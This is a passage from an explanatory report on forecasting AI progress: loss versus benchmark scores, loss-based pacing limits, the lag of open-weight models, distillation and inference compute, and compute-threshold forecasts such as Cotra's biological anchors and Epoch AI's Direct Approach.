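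Post-training is one reason why loss is an incomplete guide. Another is that loss is an average. Imagine a text of 100 tokens, of which 95 are routine and 5 are the steps that solve a problem. Two models both have an average loss of 0.50:

| Invented model | Loss on routine tokens | Loss on key tokens | Probability given to each key token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 2.40 | 9% |
| B | 0.45 | 1.45 | 23% |

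*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* identifies two main weaknesses in forecasts based on loss: averaging can hide large differences between models, and no single formula describes how performance improves on every task. For example, Model B is over 100 times as likely as Model A to produce all five key tokens, although their average losses are indistinguishable. The paper proposes a neural network that instead learns from past training runs how performance improves. Across 66 tasks, the network was 44% better on average at predicting accuracy than the standard S-shaped curves.

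### Predicting benchmark scores

Forecasters usually predict benchmark scores in two steps. They first estimate a model's loss, or the probability it gives to correct answers, from its training compute. Then they fit a second curve that converts this number into a score. The second step is less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the correlation between loss and benchmark scores as surprisingly strong but "far from absolute". In the best cases, a simple transformation of the loss gives a straight line that forecasters can extend, but a forecast that assumes this relationship where it doesn't hold can be badly wrong.

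*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites machine translation research in which loss kept falling while translation quality got worse, and a 2023 study of models that had identical losses but differed substantially on other tasks. These findings concern pretraining, so the mismatch between loss and performance would remain even if every developer used the same post-training.

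*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips the intermediate step and predicts benchmark scores directly from training compute. Accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed a predictable curve, including for models trained with different ratios of text to parameters. The direct method avoids carrying errors from one fit into the next. But each curve describes one way of training models, so it will underestimate the scores of later models if methods improve.

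Forecasts also become less reliable when they extrapolate to much more compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how well small training runs predict a larger model's pass rate, the chance that it solves a problem within a given number of attempts. Forecasts were useful when the largest run in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With only smaller runs, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

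Within that range, the error settled at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. This means a forecast between about 47% and 54% for a true pass rate of 50%, and between about 0.6% and 1.6% for a true rate of 1%. If training compute keeps growing 4× a year, it will increase 100-fold in a little over three years, so a curve fitted to the largest runs of late 2026 might be usable until early 2030. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one benchmark and one group of models.

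Finished models are harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues note that post-training can change benchmark results substantially without any change in pretraining compute. They also cite a finding that training on material similar to a test can make scores look more predictable. If newer models have had more of this training, it accounts for part of their apparent progress.

### Why capability indices show no break in 2026

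Loss on OpenAI's code started to fall much faster in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at that time. In a December 5 research note, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarizes. They think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length or check their work. A model that does this better can score higher even if its base model has hardly improved.

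Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores combine the quality of the base model with the ability to use those tokens. The note suggests that the balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models over time. Better use of tokens could have raised scores before 2026 while loss was flat, and better base models could have become the main source of gains in 2026. The indices would then show steady progress throughout, even though the source of that progress had changed.

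METR reviews such notes less than its reports, and this one offers only a hypothesis. The timing of earlier changes gives it some support. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the highest ECI score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models were introduced. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models, while the company's loss was nearly flat. Anthropic's models accelerated similarly only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this was because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

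Researchers could test METR's hypothesis by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should follow loss more closely and show a break in 2026. Until someone runs this test, forecasters should not assume that the faster fall in loss means an equally large acceleration in capabilities.

### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's record partly to support his proposal that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

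Better algorithms let a developer under a compute cap train more capable base models, but under a limit on pretraining loss they only reduce the compute needed to train a base model that sits at the limit. If algorithms improved 3× a year, a developer could reach the same loss after four years with 1/81 of the compute. It could use the saved compute for reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, neither of which the limit covers. One METR researcher, speaking personally, still thought loss was a much better basis for limits than compute, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

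Kaplan shares the aim of pacing AI development but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica reports two further objections from Anthropic. A limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, and might then progress very quickly once the limit rose, much as OpenAI did in 2026 if gw's account is correct.

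Pachocki acknowledges that losses are hard to compare between companies, that they have no direct connection to tests developers can act on, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. Without knowing that minimum, nobody can tell whether a drop of 0.1 removes most of the remaining reducible loss or only a small part of it.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a simple version in which developers train no models with a lower loss for at least a few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would be good, but less good than other proposals for pacing AI. One concern is that developers could manipulate the measure. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Inspectors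 would notice such a crude trick, but subtler versions might be harder to detect.

Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress. His 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and all reasoned before answering. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from the loss of its base model and its release date:

ECI = u + v·(loss) + w·(date)

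Here u, v and w are constants, and w is the yearly gain in ECI among models with the same loss. The estimate of w is 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best models of this kind gained 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with an interval of 35–75%. At 6.9 points a year, two years under a limit would still add about 14 points, nearly two thirds of the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

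Ivanov infers that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies, which he considers far from certain. Progress could be faster than his estimate, because developers under a limit would move staff and compute into post-training. It could also be slower, because developers who could no longer improve their base models might run out of gains from post-training sooner than they did in 2025 and 2026. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of the knowledge that post-training teaches a model to use.

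## Systems built or run with little compute

Some developers have far less compute than the leading companies, so their models offer a natural experiment on what people can build with limited compute. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The experiment is poorly controlled, however, because these developers can copy the leaders' methods and train on text generated by the leaders' models.

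### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks and better than any other open-weight model of the time. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU hours on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 beat, took 11 times as many hours on the more powerful H100 (30.84 million, as Josephson notes).

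V3 needed fewer GPU hours than Llama mainly because it performs fewer operations per token. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, while Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters. That is 11 times as many, which roughly matches the gap in GPU hours because the two models were trained on similar amounts of text. By the 6ND rule, V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

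DeepSeek's other innovations mostly compensated for its weaker chips. V3's experts, the groups of parameters it selects from, are spread across many machines, so data about each token has to travel between them. The GPUs would have spent about as much time communicating as computing, so DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that sends the data for one batch of text while the chips work on another. The company also did most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory makes them twice as fast as with 16-bit numbers. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, this changed the loss by less than 0.25%. Another technique, multi-head latent attention, compresses the record a model keeps of earlier tokens, which saves memory when the model runs.

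Josephson argues that the most important of these innovations are scale-dependent. The engineering innovations do little for a small model because a model that fits on one machine has no traffic between machines to hide, and compressing its memory hardly matters if there is memory to spare. The case for scale-dependence is weaker for the mixture-of-experts design, which Josephson's team lacked the compute to test and which Gundlach and colleagues assumed helps equally at any size.

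DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs for almost two months, which is little compute for a leading company but more than most universities could afford. V3 is therefore some evidence of what developers can achieve with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute, but not with a thousandth.

DeepSeek-V3's training run would have cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. DeepSeek said that this well-known figure excludes its earlier research and experiments. Post-training took only 5,000 of the GPU hours, partly because V3 learned to reason from the outputs of a DeepSeek model from the R1 series. The reported total also excludes the compute used to train that model.

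### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag behind proprietary models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The table adds results for Epoch AI's ECI and for narrower tests from its *Open-weight models*.

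| Test | Date | Lag of the best open-weight model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | December 2026 | 93 days (31 points) | Raschka |
| Progress Index, US models only | December 2026 | 177 days (45 points) | Raschka |
| ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

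The 93-day lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it has grown by one day every day since. Lags measured on release day therefore understate how far behind followers usually are. Leading companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The gap has not changed much. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average ECI lag at three months and 7 points.

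Chinese developers built their systems with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

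Some open-weight developers have plenty of compute, though. The best US open-weight model, Ergo, comes from Amazon, one of five companies that together own about 71% of the world's AI compute. It trails the leaders by almost twice as long as Moonshot's model does.

### The lag that compute alone would predict

Suppose a follower always had the same methods and data as the leader and differed only in having less compute. Its lag in years would be

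t = ln(r)/ln(g)

where r is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and g is the yearly growth factor of effective compute. If compute grows 4× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, g is 12. A tenfold disadvantage would then mean a lag of about 11 months, and a twentyfold disadvantage about 14 months.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently sees his company's position in much the same way. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) describes leaked minutes of a 2026 meeting with investors. According to the minutes, DeepSeek believes it trails the leading US companies by 12 to 18 months and has about a twentieth of their computing power. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes are genuine. Liang was also raising money at the time, so he had a reason to stress the shortage of compute.

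The benchmark lags of three to seven months are much shorter. With g at 12, they correspond to having only about two to four times less effective compute than the leader. To stay that close, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to use it roughly two to five times as efficiently as the leader does, unless the benchmarks overstate its models' capabilities or outsiders underestimate its compute.

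### Where the extra efficiency comes from

Distillation could explain most of it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens. That would be more than enough, since DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

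How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, it saved several-fold in pretraining compute on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. There is little evidence on broad capability. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, so distillation contributed at most a factor of six. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by several times without closing it, which is close to the two- to fivefold advantage that the lags imply.

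Followers also save compute by copying research. OpenAI's o1 showed that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek matched it within months with R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses, very tentatively, that o1 took ten times as much. DeepSeek didn't have to spend compute finding out whether the approach was worth trying. Similarly, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with about half the compute, although few details were public. The team's program scored 80% on an accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

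Though copying helps followers catch up, it gives them little lasting advantage, because leading companies can read DeepSeek's papers too. Followers also still need to run experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on these than on their final training runs. Comparing only final runs therefore understates how much compute a follower needs.

Even a developer's total compute is hard to establish. According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 NVIDIA H-series GPUs, most of them delivered in the previous two months. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Liang spoke of being able to "acquire some noncompliant chips". Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute.

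Developers can also choose training data and methods that specifically raise scores on popular benchmarks. The longer lags on cybersecurity and furniture assembly are consistent with this, because fewer developers probably optimized for those tests. But leading developers may have put more effort into cybersecurity. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI security institute found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months, so the difference from the general indices may be small.

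### If there were no leader to follow

A short lag behind the leader is weak evidence about what developers could achieve if nobody had more compute. A follower that stays four months behind improves as fast as the leader, so if the leader's rate of progress halved, the follower's would eventually halve too, and the lag could still be four months. If a legal cap froze everyone's compute, followers would also have no stronger model to distil and no expensive experiments by others to learn from.

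Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of OpenAI, one of the leading developers, grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. Developers that follow the leaders today have learned from research and models that required this growth.

Comparing models with similar training compute but different release dates tells forecasters more. Epoch AI lists several suitable pairs:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
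|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |

Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute, a gain of almost 8 points a year. DeepSeek gained about 4 points in six months with nearly constant compute, or a little over 8 points a year. Both rates are about half the 16.6 points a year that the most capable models gain.

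These pairs are the nearest thing to a test of a frozen budget on models of this size, but they probably overstate progress under a real freeze. Moonshot and DeepSeek could draw on stronger models and on other companies' discoveries. The compute figures may also leave out much of the reinforcement learning and all of the experiments. The DeepSeek comparison is also imprecise, because the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap. On the other hand, a freeze could speed up efficiency gains, because the leading companies employ many of the best researchers, who would put more effort into efficiency if they could no longer add compute. If everyone's compute were frozen, a rate somewhat below 8 points a year seems more likely.

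### Models that fit on one consumer GPU

Hardware can also limit which models someone can run. A high-end consumer GPU has roughly 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so it fits on one card. R1, which has as many parameters as V3, takes up about 335 gigabytes at the same precision and would need more than ten such cards.

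In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU lagged the leading models by a year or less. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, suggests a similar lag. It has 35 billion parameters, so a 4-bit version would fit on one such GPU. It scored 144.9 on the ECI, above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, but below OpenAI's o3, then ten months old. Epoch AI tested a version hosted by Alibaba, and a 4-bit version might perform slightly worse.

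Distillation is one reason small models improve so quickly, but it preserves less as the student gets smaller. Epoch AI compares R1 with four Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on its outputs:

| Model | Total parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
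| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability on the easier mathematics test but lost more than half of it on the other two. A forecaster who looked only at the easier test would greatly underestimate how much shrinking a model reduces its ability.

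The 32-billion-parameter model also saves mainly memory, because R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and so performs a similar number of operations. Memory limits which models a person with one graphics card can run. A company with thousands of chips can spread a large model across many of them, so it cares more about operations per token.

### The price of a fixed capability

*The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3 a year, and cheaper hardware and competition for much of the rest. If the stock of chips stopped growing, only the better algorithms would help, but they would still let the same chips run about three times as many copies of an equally capable model each year.

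Individual price comparisons can be misleading because price does not measure compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the price, but part of that gap may have been OpenAI's profit margin. DeepSeek was apparently not selling at a loss, since a month later it estimated its profit at 545% of its costs, as ChinaTalk reports.

Prices fall only for tasks that models can already do. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, the cost of a task drops dramatically once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

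### When more inference can replace training

A developer who cannot train a better model can let an existing one reason for longer or try more often. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success. At 1% it needs about 230 attempts, and at 0.01% about 23,000. More inference can therefore make up for a somewhat weaker model, but the compute needed soon becomes impractical for problems far beyond the model's ability. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

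Making extra attempts helps only if there is a way to identify a successful one. Software exploits are easy to check because they either work or fail. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000. GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, but an attacker who could spend that much per attack would not have needed a better model.

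Without a reliable way to check answers, making more attempts can reduce accuracy. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the most common of many answers will almost certainly be wrong.

On broad tests, extra inference compute adds little to models that already reason at length. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more compute on each answer. On Epoch AI's ECI, the Pro versions scored higher than the standard versions by 0.5 points for GPT-5.2, 1.6 for GPT-5.4 and 1.1 for GPT-5.5. The largest of these gains equals about five weeks of progress at the leading edge, and all of them are well within the uncertainty of the scores.

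Knowledge is harder to replace than reasoning. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's smaller "mini" models often do worse than the full-sized ones on questions that require many facts. Longer reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned, although a search engine sometimes can.

Errors also compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time completes the task only 37% of the time. More compute can raise that figure considerably if the agent detects its errors and repeats the failed steps. If it doesn't detect them, it needs a lower error rate, which usually requires more training.

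Reinforcement learning also uses inference compute, because the model has to produce huge numbers of attempts. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can fully replace it. Developers with few chips therefore have to divide them between serving customers, running experiments and reinforcement learning. This is getting harder because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

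## Forecasts based on a compute threshold

Loss records and benchmark scores describe AI systems that already exist. Forecasters who want to date a far more capable system often treat training compute as the main obstacle. They estimate how much compute it would take to train the system with current algorithms, project the growth of effective compute, and find the year in which the second figure reaches the first. The wait in years is

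t = log(T/E)/log(g)

where T is the required compute, E is the effective compute of today's largest training run and g is its yearly growth factor. T is by far the hardest of the three to estimate, because nobody has yet trained such a system.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) based T on the human brain. TAI stands for transformative AI, which in her report means a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

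Cotra estimated that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. She assumed that a transformative model would be less efficient and need about 10^16 per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Neural networks of 2020 had a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, which implied a model with about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Training compute is then

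training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of training examples, with K and α taken from research on scaling. H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change improved or worsened the model. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. Learning new skills as efficiently as people do might have a horizon of months or years, because natural selection could act on that ability only over whole generations.

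With K at 1,700, α at 0.8 and a horizon of 8.8 hours, the formula gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra used a range of values for each quantity and got a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. She considered the horizon her biggest uncertainty, so she made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons. She also made three estimates based on other biological quantities.

| Hypothesis | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
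|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like model, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like model, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like model, horizon of weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
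| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | | 10% |

A brain running for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10^24 operations. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI systems need much more experience than people: GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. She then reduced the probability of every requirement below 10^27 FLOP, reasoning that companies could already afford such runs and would have built a transformative model if that much compute were enough. This raised the lifetime median to 10^28 FLOP.

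She estimated the computation performed over evolution by multiplying 10^16 seconds by 10^25 operations per second. For that rate, she assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with about as much brainpower as a nematode worm. The resulting median is ten trillion times the lifetime median.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra projected effective compute from three trends. Better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years, and the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these trends would multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, and by less than 2 once spending reached its cap.

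Cotra's resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She assumed that if all six hypotheses were too low, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### How the inputs move the date

The table below gives the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement. It starts from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3, and doesn't include any cap on spending.

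| Requirement (2020 algorithms) | Growth of 2.5× a year | 3.6× | 10.7× | 25× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 2045 | 2038 | 2030 | 2027 |
| 10^34 FLOP | 2048 | 2040 | 2031 | 2028 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 2050 | 2042 | 2032 | 2029 |
| 10^38 FLOP | 2058 | 2047 | 2035 | 2031 |

A tenfold change in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by two and a half years at the slowest growth rate and by less than a year at the fastest. A tenfold change in the growth rate, from 2.5× to 25× a year, moves the date by about 20 years for a requirement of 10^34. Forecasters can therefore disagree widely about the brain and still get similar dates, but a modest error in the growth rate adds up every year.

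With compute frozen, each further tenfold increase in effective compute would take about two years if algorithms improved 3× a year and almost six years if they improved 1.5× a year.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed estimating T from scaling laws rather than from brains, and Epoch AI built a forecast on their method, the Direct Approach. The method assumes that a model could transform the economy if it wrote scientific papers that expert readers could not tell from human ones. The forecast therefore requires estimating how much text a reader must see to tell the difference.

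Reducible loss links a model's compute to how easily a judge can tell its text from a person's. Each token gives an ideal judge a little evidence about which of them wrote the text. On average, that evidence, measured as the change in the log odds, roughly equals the model's reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss therefore doubles the amount of text the judge needs. Human judges are about 53 times slower than an ideal one, according to an internal poll at Epoch AI.

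The same poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for how long the text would have to fool a human judge. The range's logarithmic midpoint is about 21,000 tokens, equivalent to 400 tokens for an ideal judge. If the judge starts with even odds and stops at 90% certainty, the evidence needed is ln 9, or 2.2, so reducible loss must fall to 2.2/400, or 0.0055. A model with Chinchilla's training budget has a reducible loss of about 0.22. Under the 2022 scaling law, cutting that 40-fold takes over ten billion times as much compute, or about 10^34 FLOP.

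This is close to Cotra's medium-horizon estimate, but the agreement means little. Making the text ten times as long raises the required compute about three million times, so the 80% range for text length alone spreads the compute estimate over 13 orders of magnitude, as wide as the gap between Cotra's median estimates for the lifetime and evolution anchors. The method also relies on guesses about readers instead of biology, and it extends the scaling law ten orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla.

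Epoch AI describes the resulting compute requirement as a soft upper bound. Imitating human writing this well would be one way to automate science, but developers may find a way to produce good reasoning with less compute. The bound would fail if a model could write convincing papers without being able to do the research. To get a central estimate from the bound, Epoch AI moved each requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP, keeping five sevenths of the distance on a logarithmic scale. For example, a requirement of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30. Epoch AI chose the size of this adjustment by judgement, and the adjustment makes the threshold much easier to reach.

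The method, combined with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, gave a median of 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI presented these dates as an illustration of what past trends imply, not as its overall view.

### Scoring the forecasts

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's inputs with what happened later. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, which drew on Epoch AI's data. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of compute were both close. Compute grew somewhat faster than she expected because developers trained their models for longer, which she had not accounted for.

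Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year. Epoch AI's figure is 200%, or 3× a year. According to Alexander, effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the expected 3.6× (the 2.5× calculated above applies only from 2025). Algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference between 10.7× and 3.6× on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra's estimate came mainly from one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012. The amount had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years, because researchers could optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. She also wrote that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic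 progress".

By 2019 AlexNet's score had become easy to reach, which made algorithmic progress look slow. The Direct Approach also used data on image recognition, but from a later study that found progress of about 2.5× a year. Its starting figure was therefore much closer to the 3× that Epoch AI now reports for language models.

In 2023, Tom Davidson published an extended version of Cotra's model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the date became 2030. In the simple table above, raising growth from 3.6× to 10.7× similarly moves the date for a requirement of 10^34 FLOP from 2040 to 2031.

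Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one input was badly wrong. That is a fair reading of the inputs, although the 3× figure is uncertain. The retrospective could not test the compute requirement, because nobody knows yet when transformative AI will arrive.

The largest pretraining runs, which now use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, allow a partial test of these forecasts. If algorithms have improved 3× a year since 2020, these runs are equivalent to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 40 times the lifetime median. The world economy has not accelerated as it did in the Industrial Revolution, so the lifetime hypothesis looks too low, as Cotra suspected. The short-horizon median is about 30 times higher than today's equivalent, and growth of 10.7× a year would reach it in less than a year and a half. But with algorithmic progress of 10× a year, developers would already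 have passed the short-horizon median, and with 2× they would have only just passed the lifetime median.

The Direct Approach has been tested less. It gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so the fact that it did not arrive by then is unsurprising. The forecast's median date is still three years away.

Alexander also argues that AI systems' performance has ruled out the shortest horizons. By early 2026 they could do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day, without being transformative. However, the length of a task is different from Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns the feedback a model needs in training. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, and the resulting skills have carried over to much longer tasks. Cotra had listed such transfer as one reason a short training horizon might be enough. The rapid growth in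 the length of tasks AI systems can do is therefore some evidence for her short-horizon hypothesis.

### What brains can tell forecasters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, rejected the whole method. He argued that brains and computers are designed so differently that the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much an AI will need. He also expected researchers to find new methods that no one could model as a steady improvement in algorithms. *Bio Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute, quotes a dialogue in which Yudkowsky predicts that, two years before the end of the world, someone will publish a biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

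Earlier forecasts give him some support. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a group that now extrapolates benchmarks instead, recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict AGI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict the late 2020s, which looks far better today. The group considers this a surprisingly good record overall, but Moravec's two dates were 30 years apart, which shows that the method leaves a lot to judgement.

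The evolution estimate is the easiest to criticize, since nobody would design an AI system by simulating worms and other animals. Cotra pointed out that DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, with less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolution. She used evolution mainly as a generous upper limit, and gave a 90% probability that the total computation performed over evolution, or less, would be enough. The objection is stronger against her central estimates, which assume that an artificial system needs about ten times the brain's computation.

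Alexander replies that no new paradigm has been necessary so far and that scaling has mostly continued as Cotra expected. He regards the reasoning models of 2024 as too small a change to matter on a scale of a dozen orders of magnitude. But a forecast that tracks only training FLOP leaves out the large gains these models brought. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning worked sooner than expected or because people found something better. His doubts about a 2050s date have held up better than his prediction of a new paradigm.

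### A single threshold and uneven progress

A threshold forecast gives one compute requirement and one date for a change that may take years and affect some skills before others. Cotra expected models trained with short horizons to be able to automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of economically valuable work, such as customer service and routine coding. This could happen long before any model counted as transformative. She also noted that OpenAI's system for the video game Dota beat people through excellent short-term tactics, although its long-term strategy was mediocre.

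Open Philanthropy, which Cotra wrote her report for, later published Davidson's attempt to deal with this. He replaced the threshold with a range, from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could perform all of them. His best guess was that reaching the top of the range would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching the bottom. Effective compute would grow that much in about four years at 10.7× a year, in about seven at 3.6×, and in more than eight if compute stayed fixed and algorithms improved 3× a year. The range can represent gradual change, but it still assumes that one quantity, effective compute, determines which tasks AI can do.

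### Whether the wide range was useful

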